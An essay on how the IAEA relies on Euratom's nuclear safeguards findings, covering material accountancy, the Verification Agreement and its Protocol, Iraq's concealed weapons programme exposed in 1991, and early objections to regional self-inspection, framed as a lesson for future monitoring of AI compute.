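# Independent IAEA Conclusions and Reliance on Euratom Findings after Iraq, and the Lesson for Regional Records of AI Compute

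## How the IAEA and Euratom came to inspect the same nuclear material

Two international inspectorates check civil nuclear material in the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants worldwide. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has inspectors who belong to the European Commission and work only inside the Community. Both bodies apply safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring used to verify whether nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The IAEA must reach an independent conclusion, meaning one based on evidence it can vouch for, whoever collected it. In Europe, much of that evidence comes from work it shares with Euratom, and there has long been disagreement over how much work the IAEA can share and still reach an independent conclusion.

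A similar dispute may one day arise over artificial intelligence. If states agree to monitor the computing power used for AI, an international verifier might have to work from a regional authority's records of AI chips and their use. Nobody has set up such an arrangement. The nuclear arrangement, in force since 1977, is one of the few that offer relevant experience.

### Two inspectorates

France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries signed Euratom's treaty in March 1957. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) traces the project to a fuel shortage, a wish for European integration and a wish to ensure that West German nuclear work stayed peaceful. The founders gave Euratom unusual powers. It owned the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil programmes, and its inspectors dealt directly with the companies that ran the plants. A 1959 regulation required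 those companies to describe their installations, and a 1960 regulation required them to keep accounts of their material, report stocks and movements, and open their operating records on demand. A company that broke the rules risked a warning, the withdrawal of its material or a Commission takeover of its operations. But some companies filed late or not at all in the early years, and France kept its military plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte exempt from inspection.

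The governments that accepted Euratom's inspectors did not want IAEA inspectors. Ozga quotes a Euratom official, Max Konstamm, who feared that IAEA inspection would bring Soviet and Eastern bloc nationals "into the heart of Europe". Industry worried about commercial secrets. Jean Monnet, the French diplomat who had campaigned for Euratom, found it intolerable for Europe to submit to controls that the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and Britain escaped.

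The United States met this resistance in 1958, when it negotiated the supply of reactors and fuel to Euratom. It normally insisted on outside inspection of such exports, but its negotiators became convinced that the Europeans would sooner break off the talks, so they accepted Euratom's own inspections. The agreement provided for checks on whether Euratom's system worked. Ozga recounts, however, that Euratom let American officials examine its techniques but refused visits in which they could have compared the material on hand with the records. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective the system was. Critics have accused Euratom of self-inspection ever since.

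The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, required IAEA safeguards even where Euratom already inspected. Under Article III(1), every party without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards that verify it is not diverting nuclear energy to weapons. Article III(4) lets states conclude that agreement individually or as a group, and the Community's members did so as a group.

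Five Euratom members had leverage in negotiating with the IAEA because they had not yet ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. David Fischer recalls in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, which he wrote for the IAEA soon after the agreement was signed, that Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty in 1969 but let it be known that they would ratify it only after a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Talks opened in November 1971. The negotiators agreed on a text in July 1972, after seven rounds, and the parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, new members of the Community, gave up their separate agreements with the IAEA to join this one. France, which had nuclear weapons, was not a party. Even without France, the agreement would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons under the treaty's safeguards.

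The IAEA published the treaty text in 1973 as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany ...*, a circular that specialists cite as INFCIRC/193. In the preamble, the parties explained why Euratom's members had insisted on a joint agreement. The members had already given common institutions regulatory, executive and judicial powers that could take effect directly in national law. They wanted a "verification agreement" that left the rights and obligations of the Community and its states unchanged. The parties also said they wanted to avoid unnecessary duplication. The treaty is usually called the Verification Agreement, after the phrase in the preamble.

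### How inspectors account for plutonium

The two inspectorates' work under the Verification Agreement is mostly bookkeeping. They divide a plant into material balance areas, zones where the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The operator keeps a running account of each area and takes a physical inventory from time to time.

Suppose that a plant opens the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 38 kg. The books should then show 102 kg. The operator takes stock and finds 101.2 kg. The remaining 0.8 kg is the material unaccounted for, or MUF, which the IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines by the equation

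MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. With the plant's figures, (100 + 40 − 38) − 101.2 = 0.8 kg.

*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives three possible explanations for such a gap. Somebody may have taken the material out of the plant. It may still be inside but unmeasured, for instance as residue in pipework. Or the operator may have measured all of it, but with errors that make some of it seem to be missing. In a plant that handles countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects no difference and investigates any it finds. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it expects some difference, which can also be negative, meaning an apparent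 gain of material.

The significance of a 0.8 kg gap depends on how accurately the plant can measure. The IAEA's glossary gives the standard uncertainty of a balance (one standard deviation) as 0.5 per cent for a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. With the 102 kg on the books as a rough base, 1 per cent is about 1 kg, so a gap of 0.8 kg is unremarkable. At 0.5 per cent, the uncertainty is about 0.5 kg and the gap is nearly 1.6 standard deviations. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about 6 per cent of the time, so the gap would justify asking questions but would be far from proof.

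The IAEA's benchmark is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The plant's 0.8 kg is a tenth of a significant quantity, but a state that took that much in each of ten periods would have a full one. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal weapon components within one to three weeks, so a balance closed once a year may reveal a diversion too late.

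Accountancy is less able to detect losses at large plants. At a reprocessing plant that handled 800 kg of plutonium a year, a standard deviation of one per cent would be 8 kg, a full significant quantity, so measurement error could hide a loss of that size. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that conventional accountancy appeared unable to detect with high confidence the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant processing much more than about 100 tons of spent fuel annually.

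Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. Fischer describes a reactor whose operator changes the fuel once a year or less. A seal on the reactor vessel shows whether anyone has opened it, an automatic camera records the refuelling, and inspectors check the seals on a random sample of fuel assemblies. Article 29 of the Verification Agreement gives accountancy "fundamental importance" and treats containment and surveillance, the formal terms for barriers, seals and cameras, as "important complementary measures". The Office of Technology Assessment thought that containment and surveillance contributed a good deal but found their contribution very difficult to quantify.

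These checks mainly test correctness, meaning whether the declared material is accurately described. They do far less to test completeness, meaning whether the state has declared everything it should. Every material balance at a declared plant can close even if the state has a second plant it never reported. The IAEA's duty covers both correctness and completeness. Under Articles 1 and 2 of the Verification Agreement, the states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to it. The IAEA states explicitly in its glossary that the scope of such agreements extends beyond what a state has declared.

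The routine procedures are narrower than the duty. Article 76 limits inspectors on routine visits to agreed "strategic points" and the records. If the IAEA considers its information inadequate, it may make a special inspection under Article 73, but it must first consult the Community, and it needs the Community's agreement for access to additional places. A disagreement can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work. The Board can demand urgent action before the disagreement is settled. The Additional Protocol, in force for these states since 2004, gave the IAEA more information and wider access.

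### What the Verification Agreement requires

Article 3(b) of the Verification Agreement sets the terms of the relationship between the two inspectorates. To ascertain that there has been no diversion, the IAEA must apply its safeguards so that it can verify the findings of the Community's system. Its verification must include "independent measurements and observations" and take "due account of the effectiveness" of the Community's system.

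The IAEA must verify findings, so it starts from results that Euratom has already produced. But the IAEA must do the ascertaining itself, so Euratom's satisfaction does not settle the matter. The IAEA's measurements must be independent, but it must also carry them out under "the procedures specified in this Agreement". Article 26 makes the attached Protocol part of the Agreement, so the Protocol's rules about shared inspection help determine what counts as an independent measurement.

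Articles 4 and 31 favour reliance on Euratom's findings. Under Article 4 all the parties must avoid unnecessary duplication of safeguards activities, and under Article 31 the IAEA "shall make full use" of the Community's system. The drafters did not define "unnecessary". An IAEA inspector who weighs a can of plutonium oxide an hour after a Euratom inspector weighed it has duplicated the work. Whether that duplication was unnecessary depends on what the IAEA requires before it can believe the first measurement, which the text does not specify.

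Articles 30 and 19 leave the judgement to the IAEA. Article 30 defines the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification as a statement, for each material balance area, of the amount of material unaccounted for over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. For the plant in the example, that amount might be 0.8 kg, give or take 1 kg. Fischer explains that the IAEA judges the accuracy. The conclusion covers only the areas that the state has declared, and somebody still has to infer from it whether a diversion has taken place.

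Under Article 19 of the Verification Agreement, if the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, the Board may make the reports provided for in the IAEA's Statute, including to the UN Security Council, and may take further measures. It can do so without proof of a diversion, even if the Community is fully satisfied with its own inspections. The Community cannot take the finding to arbitration, because Article 22 exempts findings under Article 19 from the tribunal that hears other disputes. However, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards carried out so far have given. That clause is not limited to the IAEA's own measures, so the Community could reasonably argue that its own inspections count.

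Article 81(b) comes closest to a test of how much reliance Euratom deserves. When the IAEA decides how intensively to inspect a plant, it must consider several signs that the Community's safeguards are effective:

- how independent the plant operators are of the Community's safeguards;
- how far the Community has put the required accounting measures in place;
- how promptly it reports;
- whether its reports agree with the IAEA's independent verification;
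- the amount and accuracy of the material unaccounted for, as the IAEA has verified them.

Fischer took the first item to mean that the IAEA had to give Euratom credit for being an impartial check on the operators. The last two items, though, depend on the IAEA having taken some measurements of its own. It can learn how far to trust Euratom's findings only by sometimes checking independently.

### The Protocol

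The Protocol sets out the working rules, most of which limit what the IAEA does separately from Euratom. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps the central accounts, checks and analyses them, and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes in inventory. The IAEA's knowledge of a plant therefore begins with figures that Euratom has already collected and checked.

The amount of inspection has a ceiling. The unit is the person-day of inspection (the text has "man-day"), one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours in a day. For a plant that handles plutonium, Article 80 of the Verification Agreement sets the yearly maximum at

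30 × √E person-days

where E is the inventory or the annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are simply kilograms. This maximum may not be set below 450 person-days. With about 100 kg, the plant in the example would get 300 from the formula and so has a ceiling of 450; a plant with 400 kg has one of 600. Within that limit, under Article 13 of the Protocol, the IAEA and Euratom agree on an estimate of the inspection each will carry out. In normal conditions the estimate becomes the actual maximum.

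The lower limit holds only while Euratom's information remains valid and Euratom keeps supplying reports, following the coordination rules and carrying out its own share of the inspections. If the IAEA believes that Euratom has not met one of these conditions, a Liaison Committee of the two bodies meets as soon as possible and may propose new estimates.

Article 14 goes furthest towards merging the two inspections. Under it, IAEA inspectors carry out their inspections during some of Euratom's. They are to exercise their inspection rights, including the right to make independent measurements, "through the observation of the inspection activities of the Community inspectors" whenever this achieves the IAEA's purposes. If the article is read literally, an IAEA inspector can carry out the IAEA's check by watching a Euratom inspector weigh a can.

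The article allows IAEA inspectors to do more than observe in two cases. The IAEA and Euratom can specify beforehand, in technical annexes called Subsidiary Arrangements, which tasks IAEA inspectors will perform themselves. During an inspection, IAEA inspectors may also go beyond observation if they find this "essential and urgent", provided that the IAEA could not otherwise achieve its purpose and that the need was unforeseeable. The inspectors make this finding themselves and do not need Euratom's permission. But if the IAEA had foreseen the need for a measurement and failed to negotiate for it, it could not invoke this exception.

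Under Article 21, Euratom must also send the IAEA its working papers for the inspections that IAEA inspectors attended, and inspection reports for all the others. The IAEA therefore receives less detailed records of the inspections it did not attend, although an auditor would want more detail on those.

Article 22 sets a similar rule for samples. The IAEA and Euratom take their samples together, from the same randomly selected batches. There is again a narrow exception, which lets the IAEA sample independently, by prior agreement, where that is necessary to keep its inspection effort low. The stated grounds do not include doubt about Euratom's samples.

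Fischer defended this design on statistical grounds. Euratom takes a "fatter" layer of samples, and the IAEA adds a "thin" layer by duplicating a proportion of them. This lets the IAEA test both the operator's figures and Euratom's with fewer inspections. His two conditions were that the IAEA can verify the measurements of both the operator and Euratom, and that samples are selected purely at random. The Protocol partly meets the second condition, since the two bodies agree in advance on random selection techniques and Euratom gives the IAEA a list of the items due for inspection. But Euratom draws up that list from information the operator has supplied, and a random draw can select only items on the list. In 1992, the New Partnership Approach extended the sharing to instruments and laboratories.

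### Europe and the model for single states

Some of this reliance is standard. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model known as INFCIRC/153, was the starting point for talks with both Euratom and individual countries. Its paragraph 7 has the same core provisions as Article 3(b). The IAEA verifies the findings of the state's system, makes independent measurements and takes due account of that system's effectiveness. A country with a purely national accounting office can therefore also expect the IAEA to rely on its findings to some extent.

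The differences lie in the standing that the Community obtained.

| Point | Model for a single state | Verification Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the other party | Sets up and maintains a system of accounting and control | Applies its own safeguards and cooperates in ascertaining that there is no diversion |
| What the IAEA takes into account | "Technical effectiveness" of the system | "Effectiveness" of the system |
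| Unnecessary duplication | The IAEA must avoid it (paragraph 31, among the procedures) | All parties must avoid it (Article 4, among the basic undertakings) |
| Ending safeguards on consumed or diluted material | The IAEA determines | The Community and the IAEA determine |

Leaving out the word "technical" could let the Community claim credit for more than good measurement, such as its legal powers or having inspectors who answer to no single government. The practical effect may have been slight because, as Fischer notes, the model agreement's criteria already include the operators' independence from the system that checks them. The change to the rule on ending safeguards has a more concrete effect, since it gives Euratom a say in a decision that the model leaves to the IAEA alone. The detailed Protocol also departs from the model, but Japan has a cooperation protocol with the IAEA too,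 as do Argentina and Brazil.

Neither text specifies how much independent work is enough. The Verification Agreement sets a maximum number of person-days that the IAEA may spend inspecting a plant, but no minimum number of measurements that it must make itself. Remeasuring every item would be hard to reconcile with Articles 4 and 31, while simply adopting Euratom's results would not satisfy Article 3(b). The parties left the balance between these extremes to "facility attachments", confidential documents that set out the procedures and person-days for each plant. The IAEA draws them up together with Euratom, whose findings it has to verify.

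## What inspectors missed in Iraq and how the IAEA responded from 1991 to 1993

Iraq had no regional inspectorate like Euratom. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and concluded its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1972, so the IAEA worked directly from the accounts of a national authority. For most of two decades, IAEA inspections found nothing alarming. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with far wider powers found a large nuclear weapons programme, parts of it on the same site that the IAEA had been visiting. At the time, the IAEA and Euratom were deciding how much inspection work to share.

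### Four locations at Tuwaitha

Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited a single site twice a year, the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre south of Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists the facilities they saw there as two research reactors (IRT-5000 and Tamuz-2), a small laboratory that made fuel, and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. Rich Hooper, who took part in 15 inspections in Iraq after the war, recalls hundreds of buildings in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations between former inspectors published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). After Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq had raised earth banks at least 30 metres high around the complex.

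Iraqi officials controlled what inspectors saw inside the banks. Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the weapons programme who later defected, said the officials escorted inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret work and spent days beforehand rehearsing answers to likely questions. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, which reports his account, adds that an Iraqi physicist had served as an IAEA inspector and Iraq had learned the IAEA's procedures in detail.

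The IAEA made its last routine inspections in Iraq before the war in 1990. One took place in early April, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The next came in November, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. On 27 November, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards in Iraq, according to a later answer (Hansard, 1990).

The announcement was correct, but it covered only the material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA had long defined its task this way. Gruemm, who headed its safeguards department in the early 1980s, wrote after the Israeli attack that inspectors should not speculate about a state's intentions. They should instead treat diversion as possible everywhere, much as airport guards treat every passenger as someone who might be carrying a weapon. The comparison has a weakness, because airport guards see every passenger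 who boards, whereas IAEA inspectors saw only the buildings that Iraq had told them about.

### Sites that Iraq never declared

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related plants, and directed the IAEA to inspect them and destroy or remove what it found. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no such material. Nine days later it admitted having the reactor fuel that the IAEA already knew about and a plant at Al Qaim that produced uranium concentrate.

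The first inspection team arrived in mid-May. Thorne describes bombed buildings that somebody had then stripped of equipment and wrecked further, scattering debris from elsewhere over the traces. At Tarmiya, a site north of Baghdad where Iraq said it made transformers, the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which they photographed but could not explain.

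The photographs went to veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team, recalls in the PNNL conversations that one veteran sorted the pictures into two piles. The veteran said the larger hall was for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent and the smaller one for enriching it further. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iraq planned to do this at Tarmiya by electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve. The United States had abandoned the method soon after 1945, and few people expected another country to adopt it.

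Intelligence photographs meanwhile showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. The discs were the magnets, and a second team searched for them between 22 June and 3 July. Iraqi soldiers twice refused the team entry to military camps. The second time, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Other inspectors chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment, while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

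On 7 July Iraq declared work on three methods of enrichment: electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported to the IAEA, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists digest of IAEA reports, lists the main sites missing from the April declaration. They included Tarmiya and its planned twin at Ash Sharqat, plants at Al Jesira that prepared uranium for enrichment, centrifuge sites at Al Furat and Rashdiya, and weapons facilities at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa. In October, after inspectors had seized documents from two buildings in central Baghdad, Iraq admitted it had built Al Atheer partly for weapons work.

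These are failures of completeness, not measurement, since the IAEA had never been to Tarmiya. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, estimates what would have happened without the war. Tarmiya had a target of 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year but was at least a year behind schedule, and the centrifuge programme was aiming for 10 kg a year from 1,000 machines. Albright, who took part in the inspections, thinks that Iraq would have had enough material for a first bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century, though he stresses that these figures are speculative. He assumes that Iraq would not have used its safeguarded material, so on his projection Iraq could have built an arsenal while the IAEA continued to report,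 correctly, that all declared material was accounted for.

Inspectors did not find everything even with wider powers, including the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Defectors identified Rashdiya, the centre of the centrifuge work, in 1991, but inspectors paid it only a cursory visit that summer and misjudged it. Iraq denied its importance until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraqi officials also denied any work on laser enrichment until 1994, when other governments tipped off the IAEA, and admitted it only after four days of questioning. The laser work had achieved little, but Rashdiya was central to the programme.

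### Undeclared work at an inspected site

The IAEA knew Tuwaitha well, and Hooper says that every part of the weapons programme began there. Inspectors missed the enrichment research because they could enter only four locations at the site, and Iraq put the research in others. Baute (2004) argues in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings if the IAEA had already had the wider authority it obtained later in the decade. That is probably right, but Iraq might have moved the work rather than given it up, since it moved its centrifuge group to Rashdiya in 1987 without the IAEA noticing.

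Iraq also deceived inspectors about one of the facilities they did visit, the safeguarded IRT-5000 reactor, by secretly using it to make plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. At the meeting recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the French governor said that Iraq had irradiated 46 fuel pins containing about 11 kg of uranium and had extracted about 3 grams of plutonium. Iraq had irradiated another 8 kg of uranium without telling the IAEA, and had made a further 11 kg into fuel for the same purpose.

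Accounts of the amount of plutonium range from 3 to 6 grams. Albright's breakdown explains most of the difference. In 1988 Iraq separated 2.26 grams from a spent fuel element that was exempt from safeguards, and it later separated 2.7 grams in breach of its agreement. Together these make about 5 grams, the figure in the IAEA's reports to the Security Council. The 3 grams that the governors discussed are the later 2.7 grams, rounded up. Thorne gives a slightly higher figure, 6 grams, for the plutonium that inspectors removed from Iraq.

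The illicit 2.7 grams was about one three-thousandth of a significant quantity. Iraq called the amount insignificant and argued that the IAEA had known the reactor's specifications and should have asked the reactor's staff to enter the irradiation in the operating records. The German governor replied that the IAEA might well have exempted such a small amount if Iraq had reported it, and that a country intending to comply would have recorded the irradiation without being asked.

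The German argument is stronger because Iraq had the duty to declare. The episode is still awkward for the IAEA, whose inspectors visited the reactor twice a year and did not learn of the irradiation until Iraq admitted it in July 1991. It comes closest to a false account of declared material, but the uranium in the pins was undeclared, so the accounts for the declared fuel could still balance. The false record was of how the reactor was used.

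### The plan to use safeguarded uranium

In mid-August 1990, within weeks of invading Kuwait, the Iraqi leadership ordered its scientists to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in Tuwaitha's reactor fuel, all of which was under safeguards. Albright puts the uranium at 39.5 kg in 175 fuel elements, with an average enrichment of about 84 per cent. Before irradiation, it contained some 33 kg of uranium-235, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

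Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they had planned to divert the fuel once the November 1990 inspection was over. When the IAEA checked the fuel that month and found it all present, the order to divert it was already three months old. By mid-January 1991 engineers had installed the extraction equipment in a shielded building at Tuwaitha and cut the ends off one fresh element. Bombing destroyed the building before they could extract any uranium.

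The weakness here was the gap between inspections. The Iraqis planned to process one fuel element a day, so all 175 would have taken almost six months. If they had started on 17 January, they would have finished about 150 by the middle of June. The next routine inspection would have been due around then, assuming the same seven-month interval as before the November inspection. Through accountancy, the inspectors would have detected that most of the fuel had been diverted, but possibly too late for anyone to act on it. Several of the post-war inspectors thought that Iraq could have completed a device by the end of 1991, and perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining technical problems.

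The accounts of declared material proved largely accurate, partly because the bombing stopped the planned diversion before it began. The first post-war team quickly located most of the safeguarded material. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel from Tuwaitha to pits in nearby farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The IAEA eventually accounted for all of the safeguarded fuel, and between November 1991 and February 1994 it shipped the weapons-usable part out of Iraq in five consignments.

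### The Board's response

On 18 July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement. The Australian governor, Michael Wilson, called it the first such case in the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 September, after inspectors had found the plutonium work during a fourth inspection, the Board noted further non-compliance and asked the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, to report it as the Statute required. The Netherlands condemned Iraq on behalf of all twelve members of the European Community.

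The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, asked the Board and Blix that September to keep working to strengthen safeguards. According to Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, Blix's staff put their first proposals to the Board by October, and the Board approved them in February 1992 after consultations. The Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections and asked states to supply design information about nuclear plants earlier. In February 1993 it endorsed a voluntary scheme under which governments would report their trade in nuclear material, specified equipment, and certain non-nuclear materials used in reactors and other plants.

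Each of these measures addressed part of the problem. The IAEA could use a special inspection to visit a hidden site if it knew where to look. A state could still build a plant in secret, but the rule on design information would put it in breach earlier. Trade reports might have shown that Iraq was buying uranium it had not declared. None of the three measures shortened the interval between routine inspections or gave inspectors routine access to the other buildings at a site like Tuwaitha. Wider access came only with the Additional Protocol, which grew out of a later review called Programme 93+2.

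Wilson writes in *International Atomic Energy Agency*, the IAEA's 1997 volume of recollections, that the Board agreed the IAEA could use information from national intelligence services, although some governments feared this would make it dependent on Washington. But the Board refused to pay for extra staff to collect and assess such information. Special inspections require grounds for suspicion, so the refusal weakened the IAEA's power to conduct them, which the Board had just reaffirmed.

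Efforts to strengthen safeguards began before the discoveries in Iraq. Mayhew notes that delegates at the treaty's 1990 review conference drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards, though the conference did not formally adopt them. Blix also raised possible improvements with the Board in February 1991, before the first post-war inspection. The discoveries made change urgent and increased political support for it.

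### Had the IAEA lacked powers or failed to use them?

Iraq's agreement already gave the IAEA the right to make special inspections. In April 1991, before inspectors had found anything, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the IAEA could request one if it had reason to believe that somebody was diverting material to military use (Hansard, 1991). Critics asked why the IAEA had never requested one, or at least sent inspectors to make spot checks around the country.

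Wilson answers that inspectors are not police and cannot search a country without its consent. Iraq would have resisted a search, and the IAEA would have needed the backing of its Board and possibly of the Security Council. He doubts it would have got that backing. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and several permanent members of the Council openly preferred Iraq. Some of the industrial countries that criticised the IAEA had let their companies sell Iraq useful equipment. He adds that the big intelligence agencies, which had far greater resources, also missed the programme.

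The argument about political backing is persuasive, but Wilson also infers that, since the IAEA had voiced no concern, it had no evidence. This is less convincing, because an organisation that does not look for evidence will have none to report. Thorne says that the press had speculated about secret work for years, although nobody had hard information. Baute, an IAEA official, writes that there were quite numerous open sources in the late 1980s, and that the IAEA would have known more about Iraq's apparent intentions if it had been able to combine them with a fuller Iraqi declaration and information from other governments. He blames the whole international community for assuming that states which had joined the treaty would keep their word.

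Canada's governor told the Board in September 1991 that the model agreement was not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately set out to evade its commitments. He also warned that the inspectors had their extraordinary powers only because Iraq had been defeated, and that the next violator might not have lost a war. Kelley (2023), a former inspector in Iraq, is harsher on the IAEA. He argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it has in practice forfeited the right to special inspections by hardly ever using it, with two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

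A lack of powers explains some of these failures better than others. At Tarmiya the IAEA had a legal power but no firm lead, and it had made little effort to find one. At Tuwaitha the routine rules kept inspectors out of most buildings, though the IAEA could have asked to see more of a site it visited twice a year. A lack of powers does little to explain why inspectors missed the plutonium, since they had access to the reactor in which Iraq made it.

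### Whether Iraq shaped the agreement with Euratom

The IAEA's reforms and its talks with Euratom ran side by side.

| Date | Iraq and the general reforms | The IAEA and Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | The Board finds Iraq in non-compliance | |
| September 1991 | The General Conference asks for stronger safeguards | The two bodies set up a joint working group |
| February 1992 | The Board acts on special inspections and design information | |
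| April 1992 | | The two bodies sign the New Partnership Approach |
| February 1993 | The Board endorses the reporting scheme | |

The IAEA and Euratom said they adopted the New Partnership Approach to stop duplicating each other's work, which was costing both of them money. Although the dates might suggest a response to Iraq, this aim was much older than the discoveries there. The Verification Agreement had required both bodies to avoid unnecessary duplication since 1973.

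Some circumstantial evidence suggests a connection between Iraq and the sharing of inspection work in Europe. The same European governments were dealing with both matters at once. Hogg told Parliament in November 1991 that Britain was working with its Community partners to strengthen the IAEA's system (Hansard 1991). The IAEA also needed inspectors. Thorne recalls that it had to staff the Iraqi inspections from resources outside its budget, and it drew many of the inspectors from its safeguards department. Sharing work in Europe would release inspectors for countries that caused more concern, and it is reasonable to suppose that officials saw this. But proving the connection would take a paper or minute from the working group that gave Iraq as a reason.

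The content of the New Partnership Approach also counts against a strong link to Iraq. It covers who inspects declared material and with whose instruments, whereas the worst failures in Iraq involved undeclared sites and material. If those failures had shaped the agreement, the IAEA and Euratom would probably have concentrated on finding undeclared activity in Europe. The chronology suggests at most that Iraq made the independence of the IAEA's conclusions a more sensitive subject just as the two bodies were agreeing to share more of the evidence. Blix addressed that subject in June 1992, two months after the agreement.

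The Iraqi case provides little evidence about whether the IAEA should repeat Euratom's measurements, because the failure in Iraq was not one of measurement. The IAEA's checks on Iraq's declared fuel were sound, and a second inspector counting the same fuel elements would not have found the undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

Iraq does not show that a regional inspectorate's findings are unreliable. The Iraqi accounts came from the government that was running the weapons programme, whereas Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission. A member state that wanted to hide a weapons programme as Iraq did would have to deceive the IAEA and either deceive Euratom's inspectors too or win their cooperation.

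The Iraq case is most relevant to inspectors' access. In Iraq, inspectors kept to the declared parts of a large site and missed work being done right beside them. In Europe, Article 76 of the Verification Agreement limited the IAEA's routine inspections to agreed strategic points and the records. Euratom could help the IAEA find such work only if its inspectors saw more of a site than the IAEA's did and passed on what they saw.

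## The view that the IAEA must measure and judge for itself

Some governments have held that the IAEA may work alongside Euratom but may not accept its findings without checking them. In their view, IAEA inspectors need their own evidence, and IAEA officials must decide what it means. This view is older than the Verification Agreement and began as an objection to Euratom itself.

### The objection to self-inspection

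In August 1965 the United States submitted a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Parties would help to apply safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", and "equivalent" meant Euratom's. Timerbaev (1999), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the delegation called this an attempt to apply "self-monitoring" to the reactors of West Germany and its partners. The main Soviet worry was West Germany, and the Soviet Union had warned since the 1950s that West Germany would use Euratom to obtain material for a bomb.

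Senior American officials took the objection seriously. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told President Johnson in December 1966 that Euratom's procedures were promising but that the Soviet Union would not accept "the inspection of our allies by our allies" (the quotation is translated back into English from Timerbaev's Russian). Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said on television that he did not doubt Euratom's safeguards. His difficulty was convincing 120 other countries, some of which might form small "families" of nations that inspected themselves. Another official, Spurgeon Keeny, predicted a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom".

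Other countries shared the Soviet Union's view. Sweden wanted a single system for all countries, Egypt wanted mandatory and uniform safeguards, and Japan, an American ally, also opposed self-monitoring. Soviet diplomats were less consistent. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006), an account by one of the American negotiators, reports that the Soviet Union refused inspection even of its own civil plants.

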